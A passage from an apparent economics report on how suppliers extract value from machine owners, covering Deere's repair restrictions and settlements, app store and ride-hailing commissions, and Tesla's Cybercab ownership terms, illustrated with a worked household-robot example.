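Jared Wilson, who farms 3,100 acres in Missouri, told a court about one such breakdown. *Farmer Fights Deere's $99M Settlement* (Neeley, 2026) reports that he couldn't install the part himself because the control unit needed reprogramming. During a four-day wait, dry weather split open soybean pods that were ready to harvest, and he lost nearly $30,000 of crops. Wilson describes it as a wait for the part, so the software lock may not explain the whole delay, but it did prevent him from using any mechanic who might have come sooner.

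A dealer's power over a farmer depends on the season. In January the farmer can wait a month for a combine to be repaired, but in harvest week the farmer will accept almost any price for a quick repair.

### The government's case and Deere's defence

Illinois and Minnesota joined the FTC's lawsuit against Deere at the start, and Arizona, Michigan and Wisconsin joined a month later. The FTC and the states accused Deere of monopolizing the market for repairs that need the full program. According to the FTC's complaint, Deere's dealers had 100% of that market and could charge more than a competitive price.

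The dealers are separate businesses, so Deere's gain from the repair restrictions came mainly from parts. Dealers buy most of their parts from Deere and fit Deere-brand parts almost exclusively, while farmers and independent mechanics often fit cheaper generic ones. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the complaint cited internal documents in which Deere treated the restrictions as a way to grow its parts business. A robot maker could also restrict repairs to sell more of its own batteries or replacement hands.

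In its formal answer to the complaint, Deere (2025) denied breaking any law. *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment* (Raza, 2026) reports that the company called the lawsuit baseless and said it couldn't monopolize a repair market in which it did no repairs. Equipment makers have also long argued that open access to the software would let owners disable emissions and safety controls. That concern is real, but it doesn't explain why an independent mechanic should be trusted less than a dealer's.

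In its defence, Deere argued that farmers knew about the repair restrictions when they bought their tractors, since the government itself said the restrictions had lasted for decades. If that is right, farmers paid less for their tractors to begin with, which compensated them for the cost of dealer repairs.

In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge Iain Johnston of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois rejected this as a reason to end the case early. A farmer may know about a restriction but not how often repairs will need the program, how far away the nearest dealer will be or how much extra the parts will cost. Johnston also doubted that the farmers' knowledge mattered much if Deere already had market power in tractors. The government alleged that Deere dominates American sales of large tractors and combines, and a company in that position would have less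 need to refund anything.

The ruling came before any trial, so Johnston took the government's allegations as true when deciding whether the case could go on. No court has found that Deere overcharged farmers.

### The FTC settlement

Deere settled with the FTC and the five states on July 8, 2026, without admitting the allegations. For ten years, it must offer farmers and independent mechanics repair tools equivalent to those its dealers have, on "fair and reasonable" terms. It must also tell its dealers not to retaliate against customers who do their own repairs. Deere will pay the states $1 million for their costs, but the settlement gives farmers no money.

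The FTC said the order would have the force of law once the judge signed it, and the agency's case page still listed the case as pending after the filing. Deere agreed to comply in the meantime. Most functions were due at once. The rest, including reprogramming without an internet connection, which matters on remote farms, were due by December 31, 2026.

The order does not set specific prices for the tools but requires them to be "fair and reasonable". That depends on seven factors, including what dealers pay, what it costs Deere to provide the tool, what other makers charge and what farmers can afford. *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2026) presents the affordability factor as protection against prices that would make the tools useless in practice. Deere must explain its prices to the FTC, which can ask the court to intervene.

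Deere doesn't have to share a new tool until more than half of its dealer locations have it. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, argues that a tool this widespread is past the trial stage and likely to affect competition. Wilson calls the same rule in the farmers' own settlement a loophole, because Deere decides how fast dealers get a tool. But Deere must report any widely released tool that it doesn't plan to share, so regulators would at least know about a lasting gap.

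The order is also limited by a company outside the case, an unnamed manufacturer that supplies the engines in some Deere machines. Deere needs this manufacturer's approval before it can open some repair functions for those engines, and the order requires only that Deere try its best to get it. A robot maker that buys its model from another company could likewise be willing to open the machine but unable to open the model, the part that matters most.

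The settlement may work better than Deere's earlier voluntary agreements with farm groups. 404 Media reported that those agreements had few or no means of enforcement, and that the repair tools were often unavailable, worse than the dealers' versions or unreasonably expensive. The FTC order does not affect a separate lawsuit over Deere's construction and forestry equipment, which was continuing in July 2026, according to the National Agricultural Law Center.

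### What the restrictions cost farmers

Farmers began filing their own lawsuits in 2022, and Deere agreed in April 2026 to settle them for $99 million. The settlement covers more than 200,000 farmers and other owners who paid for dealer repairs between January 2018 and May 2026. Johnston gave it preliminary approval, and a final hearing is scheduled for January 19, 2027, according to Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026).

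Each farmer will receive little. Up to $45 million may go to lawyers and up to $6 million to litigation expenses, according to Farm Action's *John Deere Settlement* (2026). Wilson, whom the farmers' lawyers dropped as a lead plaintiff after he opposed the deal, estimates the average payment at $240 to $395. Payments depend on hours of dealer labor and do not reflect the price of parts, from which Deere made much of its profit.

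In early December, Wilson asked the court to suspend the deadlines. *Farmer Seeks Delay in John Deere Settlement Deadlines* (Martin, 2026) reported that he had checked the records of 13 farms and found missing invoices, duplicates and repairs charged to farmers who had already sold the machine. A farmer who does nothing gets no money and still loses the right to sue over the same claims. One repair campaigner advised farmers to leave the settlement for that reason, according to *Deadline approaching for eligible farmers to opt out* (Johnson, 2026).

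According to Wilson's objection, the payouts equal 4.1% to 13.9% of the damages that the farmers' own expert estimated. If those percentages refer to the whole $99 million, the expert's estimate is about $710 million to $2.4 billion. If they refer to the $48 million left after fees, it is about half that. Across both cases, the overcharge is roughly $200 to $1,400 per owner per year, spread over 200,000 owners and more than eight years.

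The campaign group U.S. PIRG produced a larger estimate in 2023. It surveyed 53 farmers in 14 states, who said that delays from repair restrictions cost them an average of $3,348 a year. PIRG multiplied this by roughly 900,000 farms to get $3 billion a year. It added $1.2 billion because dealers charged about $59 an hour more for labor than independent mechanics did.

The survey is too small to support the national total. Farmers with a grievance were probably more willing to answer, and many American farms are small and run older tractors with little software. But PIRG counted lost crops and time, which the class settlement leaves out. Wilson's single four-day wait cost about nine times the average annual loss in the survey, so a few bad harvests may account for much of the harm.

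For most farmers, the yearly overcharge is well under 1% of the price of a machine that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Deere controlled only some repairs, and a tractor that isn't broken keeps working, whereas a robot's model supplier controls every hour of the robot's work. Hold-up could take up to $5,000 a year from the owner of the $20,000 example robot.

### Paying by the acre

Deere also charges for software that does farm work, and this charge is closer to a model fee. Its See & Spray system uses cameras and computers on a sprayer to spot weeds and opens only the nozzles above them. Farmers buy the equipment and have also paid Deere a fee for each acre they use it on.

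Deere reported that customers used 59% less herbicide on average across more than a million acres in 2024. Iowa State University measured a larger average saving in soybeans, about three-quarters, but it ranged from under half to about nine-tenths across fields. Savings depend on how many weeds a field has.

Suppose a field normally takes $20 of herbicide an acre and the software fee is $4 an acre. Suppose the equipment also adds $25,000 to the price of a sprayer that covers 2,000 acres a year for five years, or about $2.90 an acre.

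| Herbicide saved | Value per acre | Software fee | Equipment | Left for the farmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | $15.20 | $4.00 | $2.90 | $8.30 |
| 59% | $11.80 | $4.00 | $2.90 | $4.90 |
| 20% | $4.00 | $4.00 | $2.90 | –$2.90 |

When the saving is average, the farmer keeps about 40% of it, close to what American cotton farmers kept from Bt seed in its second year. In a weedy field, he loses money, because Deere's fee doesn't fall with the saving. Charging only for the acres left unsprayed would move some of that risk to Deere.

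Once the farmer owns the equipment, hold-up applies here too. He would pay up to $11.80 an acre on the average field before switching the cameras off, and at that fee his $25,000 investment would earn him nothing. His option to spray the whole field as before limits the fee, just as the option to plant ordinary cotton seed limited Monsanto's. If every grower uses the system, competition may also pass the saving on to crop buyers through lower prices, as it did with earlier farm technology.

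### What the law has changed

American farmers got most of their new access through lawsuits. Colorado passed the first state law on farm equipment repair in 2023, and it took effect in January 2024. It requires makers to give owners and independent mechanics the tools and software that dealers use. Minnesota also passed a broad repair law in 2023 but left out farm equipment, although its attorney general later joined the case against Deere.

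Deere launched a better repair program for farmers, Operations Center PRO Service, in July 2025, after the FTC had sued and Johnston had refused to end the case. The program lets owners reprogram control units, and subscriptions started at $195 a year per machine. According to Wilson, even $395 wouldn't cover one dealer visit, so the subscription looks cheap for a farmer who can do the work. The timing suggests that the lawsuits influenced Deere more than Colorado's law did, though the law may have helped.

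American copyright law forbids people to break digital locks on software, which used to be a separate obstacle to repair. Since 2015 the Librarian of Congress, who can grant exceptions for three years at a time, has let owners of tractors and cars break the locks to repair or lawfully modify their vehicles. Since 2018 owners have also been able to hire somebody to do it. But the exception doesn't allow anyone to sell a tool for breaking the locks, so it helps only people who can do it without buying one. Some farmers turned to pirated copies of Deere's dealer software instead.

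A 2021 exception to copyright law for consumer devices covers maintenance and repair but not modification. The owner of a household robot could probably use it to fix a broken arm, but not to install a different company's AI model. Copyright law gives car owners more freedom, although safety rules would still apply to new driving software. The FTC's order covers neither household robots nor cars, because it applies only to Deere's farm equipment and excludes road vehicles.

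The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, goes further on data by giving the user of a connected machine free access to the data it generates. The user can also have the maker send the data to another company, which may have to pay a reasonable charge. Since September 2026, new connected products have had to be designed to make the data accessible. A farmer could give a tractor's records to an independent mechanic, and a robot's owner could give its recordings to a rival model supplier.

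Those recordings could reduce switching costs, since a rival needs examples from the same kind of robot to adapt its model. If they cut the example owner's switching cost from $2,000 a year to $1,000, the most her present supplier could charge would fall from $5,000 to $4,000. The saving could be smaller in practice because the Act covers the data a machine collects but not the model trained on it, and nobody may use the data to build a competing machine. The maker can also withhold some trade secrets.

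Repair rights would help a robot owner mainly with the $1,000 she spends on upkeep. The supplier would still control the $3,000 model fee and decide whether to keep the model running.

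## Commissions of app stores and booking platforms

An owner who sells her robot's work can find customers herself or list the robot on a booking platform, which brings her customers in return for a commission. App stores do the same for software sellers. Apple and Google long kept 30% of most app sales, and estimates of Uber's share of fares range from 20% to more than 40%.

### Two groups, two prices

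A booking platform needs customers who want a robot and owners who have one, and neither group will join without the other. Rochet and Tirole (2003), in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, observed that such a platform has to "get both sides of the market on board". It therefore has to decide how much to charge in total and how to divide that charge between the two groups.

Suppose 300 households each book 40 hours of cleaning a year through an app at $6 an hour, and the platform keeps 25%. It collects $60 per household, or $18,000 a year. If a $10 joining fee drove away a third of the households, the platform would collect $70 from each of the remaining 200, or $14,000. If it instead gave every household a $20 voucher and this attracted 200 more, it would keep $40 on each of 500, or $20,000. In this example, the platform earns the most by paying customers to join and charging the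 robots' owners.

Owners can't easily resist a higher commission when each customer uses only one app. Suppose two platforms each have half of a town's households. An owner lists her robot on both, since this costs nothing extra. If one platform raises its commission from 25% to 35%, she can leave it, but she loses its households because they never look at the other app. So the platform only has to let her keep a little more than she would earn with the robot idle.

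The economist Mark Armstrong analyzed this situation, called a competitive bottleneck, in 2006. In a passage that Belleflamme and Peitz quote, he writes that such platforms have "monopoly power over providing access" to their own customers. But the platforms must compete for those customers, so they pass much of what they take from sellers on to buyers as low prices. In *Two-sided Markets, Competitive Bottlenecks and Exclusive Contracts*, Armstrong and Wright (2007) show that sellers get none of the gains from trade in the extreme case where buyers have a favorite platform and sellers see no difference between platforms.

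If households compared both apps before every booking, a robot owner could drop the one that charges the higher commission and still reach the same customers. The number of platforms in a town therefore matters less to her than whether customers check more than one.

Some platforms charge the opposite side from the one the theory predicts. Microsoft charged programmers little and earned its money from Windows users. The theory predicts that programmers would pay heavily, because most people use one operating system on their personal computer while many programmers write for several.

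### A 25% commission on the example robot

The example robot costs $9,000 in its first year, so its owner breaks even at $4.50 an hour when she finds her own customers. If a platform keeps 25%, she receives only three-quarters of the price, and her break-even price becomes

$9,000 ÷ (2,000 hours × 0.75) = $6 an hour

The price rises by a third instead of a quarter because the platform also takes 25% of the increase. The platform collects $1.50 an hour, or $3,000 a year, the same amount the model supplier charges.

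Whether customers or owners bear that $3,000 depends on which of them can more easily walk away from the deal. Suppose every booking in the town goes through the platform.

| Situation | Price per hour | What the commission costs each owner per year | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 robots in town when the commission starts | $4.50 | $2,250 | Owners |
| 28 robots, after some wear out | $6.00 | $0 | Customers |
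| Ten permits, price held up by scarcity | $15.00 | $7,500 | Owners |

In the first row, the owners have already bought their robots. Each still takes in $6,750 a year after the commission, more than the $4,000 she would save by stopping, so all 31 robots keep working and the price doesn't change. Over the next few years, three owners don't replace their robots, and the price rises to $6. Permit holders get no such price increase because their number was already limited, so they pay the commission out of their rent.

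Customers' alternatives can also limit the commission. If customers could get the same cleaning another way for $5 an hour, nobody would buy a robot expecting to charge $6, and the platform would have to lower its commission to 10% to keep any owners.

A commission also raises the amount an owner must charge to cover her other costs, because it applies to the whole price. If the model supplier raised its fee by $1,000 a year, an owner who found her own customers would have to charge another 50 cents an hour to cover it, while an owner on the platform would have to charge another 67 cents.

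At $6 an hour, an owner and a customer who met through the platform would both gain by agreeing on $5 privately. Platforms therefore try to keep users from dealing directly. App stores' anti-steering rules, which stop developers from telling customers about cheaper ways to pay, have led to years of lawsuits.

### What happens to a $10 purchase

If somebody in the United States spends $10 on an item in a phone game through Apple's payment system, Apple keeps $3 and the game's developer gets $7. Apple's *App Store Small Business Program* lowers the commission to 15% for developers with proceeds of up to $1 million in the previous year.

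Google used to take 30% too. Since June 30, 2026, it has charged separately for the store and for handling the payment in the United States, Britain and the European Economic Area, according to *Expanded billing choice and lower fees on Google Play* (Feng, 2026). Google charges 5% for handling the payment. Its store fee is 10% on a developer's first $1 million a year and on subscriptions. Techzine reports that the store fee on other purchases is 20% for customers who installed the app recently.

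Apple introduced new rates in the European Union on October 1 (Apple, 2026). The table shows where the $10 goes for a large developer in late 2026, ignoring sales tax.

| Store and way of paying | Platform keeps | Developer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, US, Apple's payment system | $3.00 | $7.00 |
| Apple, US, link to the developer's website | $0 for now | $10.00 |
| Apple, EU, Apple's payment system | $2.60 | $7.40 |
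| Apple, EU, another payment system in the app | $2.00 | $8.00 |
| Apple, EU, link to the developer's website | $1.50 | $8.50 |
| Apple, EU, app from another store or the web | $0.50 | $9.50 |
| Google, US and Europe, Google's payment system, new install | $2.50 | $7.50 |
| Google, US and Europe, another payment system or a link, new install | $2.00 | $8.00 |

A developer who leaves Apple's or Google's payment system must pay another company to process card payments. Apple used to charge 3% for this in Europe. If another company charges the same, a European developer who switches payment systems inside the app pays 23% instead of 26%, a small saving given that customers must enter their card details again.

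In Europe, Apple also collects 5% on digital sales in apps that it does not distribute and whose payments it does not process. This fee is closer to a model fee than to a booking commission, since Apple charges it for the use of its technology.

### Court cases and European rules

Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple and Google in 2020. American courts found that Apple's anti-steering rules limited competition and ordered it to let developers link to other ways of paying. Apple allowed the links but charged 27% on purchases made through them, only three points below its usual rate. In 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found Apple in contempt of court and barred it from charging any commission on those purchases.

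The appeals court upheld the contempt finding but ruled that Apple may charge for costs "genuinely and reasonably necessary" to coordinate the links. In August 2026, Apple proposed 15% for standard apps, 10% for subscription renewals and some special programs, and 5% for small businesses, according to MacDailyNews' *U.S. Supreme Court clears path for App Store commission showdown* (2026). The site openly sides with Apple but also reports that critics, including Epic, think the permitted rate could be close to zero.

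The US Supreme Court is separately reviewing the contempt finding and will hear arguments on January 11, 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Epic wants Apple punished for following letter but not spirit* (2026). Levytam (2026) reported in *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* that 32 states, the District of Columbia, Spotify and Microsoft have sided with Epic. As of mid-November, American developers still paid Apple no fee on outside links, according to Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026).

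Google faces a stronger remedy, an October 2024 court order to carry rival app stores inside its own Play Store and share its app catalog with them. Google and Epic later proposed a milder settlement but withdrew it in July 2026. Siddiqui (2026), in *Android’s biggest store-within-a-store shakeup starts next week*, reported that Google would carry the rival stores in the United States from July 22. Google charges each store $5,000 a year for security and policy reviews, and developers can keep their apps out of the rival stores.

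Nancy Rose, an economist at MIT, told the court that Google and Epic's settlement would probably not let rivals overcome their "long-standing network-effect disadvantage" in good time, according to a news report quoted in *Google and Epic Cancel Settlement, Third-Party App Stores* (Tsai, 2026). A new store needs apps to attract customers and customers to attract apps. Sharing Google's catalog gives it apps from the first day. A new booking platform for robots would have the same difficulty, and a court could help it by making the dominant platform share its listings.

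The European Union's Digital Markets Act sets rules for the largest platforms. Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026) reports that Apple added new terms with each concession. In January 2024, it agreed to allow rival stores but introduced a fee of €0.50 a year for each installation beyond the first million. A free app with five million installations could therefore owe €2 million a year without selling anything. The European Commission fined Apple €500 million in April 2025 over its anti-steering rules. The terms that began in October 2026 replace the installation fee with the 5% commission. Australia's top court has also ordered Apple to allow rival app stores, according to TechRadar's *Apple just got slapped for 'non-competitive conduct' by Australia’s top court*.

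### Do buyers gain when a commission falls?

Choi (2025), in *What Happens to App Prices when Developers Pay Lower Commission Fees?*, studied developers who accepted Apple's optional European terms between March and September 2024. Their commission typically fell by about ten percentage points. Choi compared prices in the three months before and after each developer switched, using 41 million transactions for about 21,000 products.

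Developers kept the price the same or raised it on 91% of products. They saved €20.1 million in commissions in three months, and 86% of that went to developers outside the EU. Some of the few price cuts would have happened anyway. For the developers who switched in September 2024, Choi found cuts on 7% of products after the switch, compared with 4% around the same date a year earlier, when nothing had changed.

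Apple paid for the study, which supports its case against the Digital Markets Act. Choi looked only at App Store prices, so the study would miss cheaper offers on developers' own websites. An eight-month window for the earliest developers gave nearly the same result, but eight months is still a short time for developers to decide whether to build new products. The blog Pixel Envy objects that prices aren't the only measure of the law, since small developers can invest the money they save.

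Economics gives a good reason to expect Choi's result. Suppose a developer sells a digital item that costs nothing to supply, and sales fall by 1,000 for each extra dollar on the price, reaching zero at $10. Revenue is then highest at $5. The developer earns the most at that price whether it keeps 70% of the revenue or all of it, so it charges $5 either way.

The answer changes when each sale brings in other income, such as advertising, or has a cost of its own.

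| What the developer sells | Best price with a 30% commission | Best price with no commission |
|---|---|---|
| An item that costs nothing to supply | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| An item that also earns $1 of advertising per buyer | $4.29 | $4.50 |
| An item that costs $1 per buyer to supply | $5.71 | $5.50 |

In the second row, cutting the commission raises the price. The commission applies to sales but not to advertising, so a developer who pays 30% prefers a low price and more viewers. Economists call this effect the Edgeworth paradox. *App Store Competition* (Llanes and Madio, 2025) applies it to app stores and finds that a lower commission reduces prices only when serving a customer costs more than the other income that customer brings.

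A robot's work has costs, including electricity, wear and the machine itself, so it resembles the third row. Owners who offer the same cleaning also compete with each other, while a game developer is the only seller of its game. If a platform cut its commission from 25% to 15%, the example robot's break-even price would fall from $6 to about $5.29, and competing owners would eventually pass the saving on to customers. Findings about apps therefore probably understate how much robot customers would gain.

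South Korea provides a weaker test of the same question. In September 2021, it became the first country to stop app stores from forcing developers to use the store's own payment system. *Early Evidence on the Effects of Open Mobile In-App Payment Systems* (Chang and Miller, 2025) compared installations and revenue in Apple's store there with those in its stores in other countries from January 2021 to December 2022, and found no evidence of a substantive change. But Apple still took 26% from developers who used another payment system, only four points less than before, so developers had little saving to pass on. Mobile Dev Memo's *INSERT COIN* argues from research on value-added tax that buyers would probably get only part of a commission cut.

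Llanes and Madio also doubt that a second app store on the same phone would lower commissions. In their model, one store comes with the phone and the other takes effort to install. Developers choose to charge the same price in both, so customers have no reason to install the second, and the first can set its commission as if it had no rival. Letting developers sell outside the stores works better, and in the model it always helps both them and customers. For a robot owner, permission to take direct bookings could similarly be worth more than a second booking platform.

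### The phone's owner is a customer

In an app store, the developer pays the commission, and the phone's owner is the customer the platform wants to attract. She pays the commission indirectly only when developers include it in their prices. She rarely earns money from the phone.

She may even get part of the commission back when she buys the phone, since a company that expects to earn from a customer's apps can afford to sell the phone for less. Llanes and Madio cite work by Joshua Gans, who found that eliminating app commissions would raise phone prices. But Apple makes most of the phone industry's profit, so it still charges well above cost for its phones. They might be even more expensive without the commissions, but nobody has observed this.

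A household that uses its robot only for its own chores, and buys extra skills from the maker's store, would pay the store's commission through the price of each skill, if at all. An owner who rents out her robot is a seller, so the commission on each rental comes out of her rental income.

### Uber's share of the fare

Uber drivers are much more like the robot owner, since they supply the car and the work while Uber supplies the passengers. A driver can take the car to another app, but without a list of customers.

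Uber used to pay drivers a set rate for each mile and minute. Under its newer system, which it calls upfront or dynamic pricing, an algorithm sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Uber's share of the fare, or take rate, therefore varies from trip to trip.

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), a study led by Reuben Binns at Oxford, examined how much Uber kept. Drivers used their right under British data protection law to request their records from Uber, then shared them with the researchers. The data covered 258 drivers and more than 1.5 million trips, according to the University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber’s algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse*.

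Uber's median share of fares rose after dynamic pricing began, and its share of some fares reached 50%. Uber also took a larger percentage of expensive trips than of cheap ones. Passengers paid more, but according to NELP (2025), an American advocacy group for low-paid workers, drivers' average hourly pay before expenses fell from £22.20 to £19.06, or about 14%. NELP puts Uber's share in Britain at around 30%.

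Uber replied that its share was not that high when averaged over a week and had "remained stable for many years". Since December 2024, it has told drivers its average share for each week, but not its share of each trip.

According to NELP, Len Sherman of Columbia Business School estimated that Uber's share of US fares rose from about 32% at the start of upfront pricing to 42% by the end of 2024. In 2026, Sherman reviewed nine years of records from three drivers in Dallas, Miami and Tampa who had completed about 50,000 trips between them. The Rideshare Guy's *Uber Is Keeping More Than Half the Fare in Some Cities* reports that Uber now keeps more than half the fare on some rides, compared with 15% to 20% about a decade ago. The gap between fares and drivers' pay began to widen in 2019, when Uber cut that pay, and grew sharply after upfront pricing arrived in 2022.

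*FairFare* (2025) describes a tool that lets drivers pool their records for labor organizers, and reports a lower figure for Uber's share, based on more drivers. Estimates vary a lot with the data and with how that share is defined.

| Estimate | Data | Uber's share |
|---|---|---|
| Sherman | US, end of 2024 | 42% |
| *FairFare* | 45 US drivers, 76,625 rides, 2017 to 2024 | 30% |
| Binns and colleagues, as NELP reports | 258 UK drivers, over 1.5 million trips | About 30% |
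| Uber | US average after insurance costs | About 20% |

Uber published the last figure in response to a test of its fares by Consumer Reports, an American consumer organization. Uber said the test distorted drivers' pay, which depends partly on the distance to the pickup, because the volunteer drivers and riders sat in the same room. In response to Sherman, Uber gave an average share of 21% for the third quarter of 2025, according to The Rideshare Guy.

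Insurance could explain much of the gap between 20% and 30%. In the *FairFare* data, the average passenger paid $24.71 and Uber kept $7.44. If about $2.50 of that went to insurance, Uber's share would be 20%. Drivers who worked alone would have to buy some of this insurance themselves, so Uber has a reasonable case for leaving it out of its share. But a driver comparing the app with private customers needs to know the whole difference between the fare and her pay. Samples of three or 45 volunteers can't represent all American drivers, so the direction of Sherman's results is more reliable than the exact percentages.

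In September 2026, the campaign group Worker Info Exchange International took Uber to court in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven European countries. The group claims that Uber's dynamic pay system has cost affected British drivers an average of £5,300 a year since 2021 (Richardson, 2026, *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*).

If drivers left whenever their pay fell, the increase in Uber's share would eventually come entirely from passengers. The study of Uber fares by Hall and colleagues suggests that this happens, since hourly earnings gradually returned to their earlier level after each fare change. The British results suggest that drivers can still earn less for years before then.

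A robot owner would be worse off if the platform priced each job separately than if it took a fixed 25% commission. If a customer would pay $15 an hour for robot cleaning, the owner earns $11.25 under the fixed commission. A platform that sets both the customer's price and the owner's pay can charge the same $15, offer her $4.50 and keep 70%. Once she has bought the robot, the platform could offer her little more than the $2 an hour that covers upkeep and the model fee, and she would still do better by accepting than by stopping.

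### What robot platforms charge so far

Robot platforms are still trying to attract both owners and customers. Agibot's rental platform in China, Qingtian Zu, waived its fees for rental firms' first three months and offered customers 1-yuan trials. Owners can't tell from these early terms what they will pay once customers are used to booking there.

Even an ordinary commission would take most of the profit Chinese owners make at current rental rates. At 1,000 yuan a day, an owner has about 300 yuan left after costs, by TMTPost's estimate, and a 25% commission would take 250 of it. These owners have some protection because many also find customers through dealers and their own contacts.

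Robot makers have also begun to open app stores. In December 2025, Unitree launched one where owners of its humanoids can download ready-made movements such as dances. These mostly help owners who perform with their robots, and they give no owner a lasting advantage because every G1 owner can download the same dance. A firm that programs its own routines, as Xingshu does, can sell something its competitors lack.

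At Tesla's April 2019 investor event, Musk said the company would keep 25% to 30% of the revenue from owners' cars. At those rates, the example robot's work would need to sell for $6 to $6.43 an hour for its owner to break even. Musk's figures are more than seven years old and came from a presentation, so they don't bind Tesla.

Tesla could collect the same amount in other ways, because it supplies both the model and the platform. If the example robot's supplier dropped its $3,000 fee and took a third of the revenue instead, the break-even price would still be $4.50. So a buyer comparing a free model with a paid one also needs to know the commission.

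The number of bookings could matter more than the commission. A platform that runs its own cars or robots can send customers to them first and use other people's machines only when its own are busy. If that left the example robot with 1,200 hours of work instead of 2,000, its owner would take in $7,200 at $6 an hour and pay $1,800 in commission. With costs still at $9,000, she would lose $3,600 a year, even with the commission rate unchanged.

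Owners of cleaning robots may avoid high commissions more easily than owners of driverless cars. A taxi passenger usually wants whichever car is nearest, while a household wants the same cleaning every week and can call the owner directly after the first visit. An Uber driver can make such private arrangements because Uber doesn't control the car. But if the company that runs the booking platform also supplies the robot's model, it could block the robot from doing jobs booked elsewhere, unless the owner's contract prevents this.

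## What the sales contract lets the owner do

Tesla's sales agreement for the Cybercab, a two-seat driverless car with no steering wheel or pedals, restricts the owner's right to take jobs booked elsewhere, though a contract could instead protect that right. In November 2026, Tesla invited selected customers to buy a Cybercab for $29,990 plus a compulsory subscription. The terms let Tesla make many decisions that car owners normally make. An economic theory of ownership helps explain what those decisions are worth.

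### The right to decide what the contract leaves out

In 1986, the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued that who owns a machine matters only because real contracts can't cover every future situation. They defined the owner as the party with residual control, the right to decide what happens in situations the contract doesn't cover. Hart and John Moore developed the idea in 1990, treating ownership as the power to keep others from using a thing.

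Suppose the example robot's owner could spend $1,500 learning to clean dental clinics and earn an extra $2,500 from it. If she alone decides what jobs the robot takes, she gains $1,000. Now suppose she needs the model supplier's consent for paid work, the contract doesn't mention clinics, and she has already spent the $1,500 when she asks. She and the supplier bargain over the $2,500, which neither can get without the other. An even split gives her $1,250, so she loses $250. If she foresees this, she won't learn the work, and the $1,000 gain will be lost.

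The argument also supports some control for the supplier. A company improves its model because it expects to charge for it, and it would spend less on improvements if owners could copy the model or stop paying and keep it. Under the theory, control should go to whoever's effort matters most. That is a good reason for a supplier to control its model, but a much weaker reason for it to control who may buy a used robot.

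Hart and Moore also found that assets useful only together should have one owner. Tesla can stop the buyer of a Cybercab from using the only software that drives it, while she can withhold only one car from a growing fleet, so her legal title to the car gives her very little bargaining power.

### What a Cybercab owner may do

The owner of an ordinary car has the right to use it, lend it, earn money with it, sell it, repair it, change its software and keep driving it after the manufacturer goes bankrupt. A sales contract can give the buyer some of these rights without the others. *Tesla's Cybercab* (Muller, 2026) describes the first Cybercab purchase agreements, which the news site Axios obtained.

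| Right | Position of a Cybercab owner in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Use | Only with a paid subscription, in areas that Tesla chooses and can change |
| Lend | Generally only if the owner rides along; Tesla can allow exceptions in its app |
| Earn money | Only with Tesla's authorization |
| Sell or transfer | Only with Tesla's permission; penalty of at least $50,000 |
| Repair | The subscription includes routine maintenance |
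| Change the software | Tesla supplies the only software that drives the car |
| Keep it working without Tesla | No manual controls to fall back on |

No customer had a Cybercab when Tesla published these terms. Potter reports in *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory* that the first deliveries are due in December 2026, starting in Austin.

**Where it can drive.** Tesla supports the car in parts of eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to Potter. EconoTimes' *Tesla Puts Cybercab Ownership Behind a $299 Monthly Subscription* (2026) reports that the map for privately owned cars may differ from the one for Tesla's own taxi service. Tesla could therefore serve an airport with its own taxis but not support privately owned cars there.

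Suppose the supplier changed the area where the example robot may work, and the owner lost a fifth of her 2,000 hours a year. At $4.50 an hour, her annual revenue would fall by $1,800, and she would save perhaps $200 in wear. Her net loss of about $1,600 would be more than the $1,000 she counted on as her ordinary return for the first year.

**Lending.** This restriction rules out renting the car to a neighbor and makes it harder for two families to share one. Two households that each used the example robot for ten hours of chores a week would pay about $8.30 an hour, half what either would pay alone.

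**Paid work.** In 2016, Tesla's website already warned that owners could earn money with self-driving cars only on Tesla's own network. At the Cybercab's unveiling in 2024, Musk still described a car that would earn money while its owner slept. EconoTimes reports that the new agreement requires authorization to use the car on Tesla's network or any outside ride-hailing, delivery or rental platform. TechSpot's *Tesla is selling the Cybercab to private buyers* (2026) describes paid work as banned outright. The difference hardly matters yet, because Tesla's network is still closed to customers' cars. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI work, has said the network might open to them between April and June 2027.

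The power to refuse outside platforms matters even after Tesla opens its own. Suppose a family could sell 1,000 spare hours of the example robot's time a year at $4.50 an hour. After $500 for wear, it would clear $4,000. If the supplier allows bookings only through its own platform, the robot would otherwise sit idle, so the platform could keep almost $4,000 of the $4,500. If the family could also list the robot on a rival platform that keeps 25%, it would clear $2,875 there, and the supplier would have to match that to keep the family's bookings. The right to use other platforms is therefore worth up to $2,875 a year to the family, even if it never uses one.

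**Resale.** The minimum penalty is two-thirds more than the car's price, so nobody will sell without permission. Without the option to sell, the owner loses her protection against a higher fee. After a year with the example robot, she would sell if her fee rose above $3,200, but if she can't sell, she will accept a fee of almost $8,000. A bank may also lend less against a car that it can't freely repossess and sell.

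Tesla can disable a car remotely. If the example robot's supplier did this, its owner would lose $750 of revenue a month. Even if she stopped paying for the model and upkeep, she would be about $417 a month short of covering her user cost. An owner in a dispute with Tesla would have good reason to settle quickly, even if the owner was in the right.

### When the fee or the terms change

TechSpot reports that Tesla must give Cybercab owners 30 days' notice before raising the subscription price, and that Tesla treats continued use after a rule change as agreement to the change. The same notice protects other Tesla owners much better, because they can cancel the driving software and steer the car themselves.

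| Term | Cybercab | Driving software on other Teslas, US | Driving software, Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a price rise | 30 days | One month | At least 30 days |
| When Tesla may cut off the service | If the owner breaks the agreement or the subscription lapses | If the owner misuses the software or stops paying | Also on 14 days' notice without giving a reason |
| Car without the service | Can't use public roads | Still drives with a person at the wheel | Still drives with a person at the wheel |

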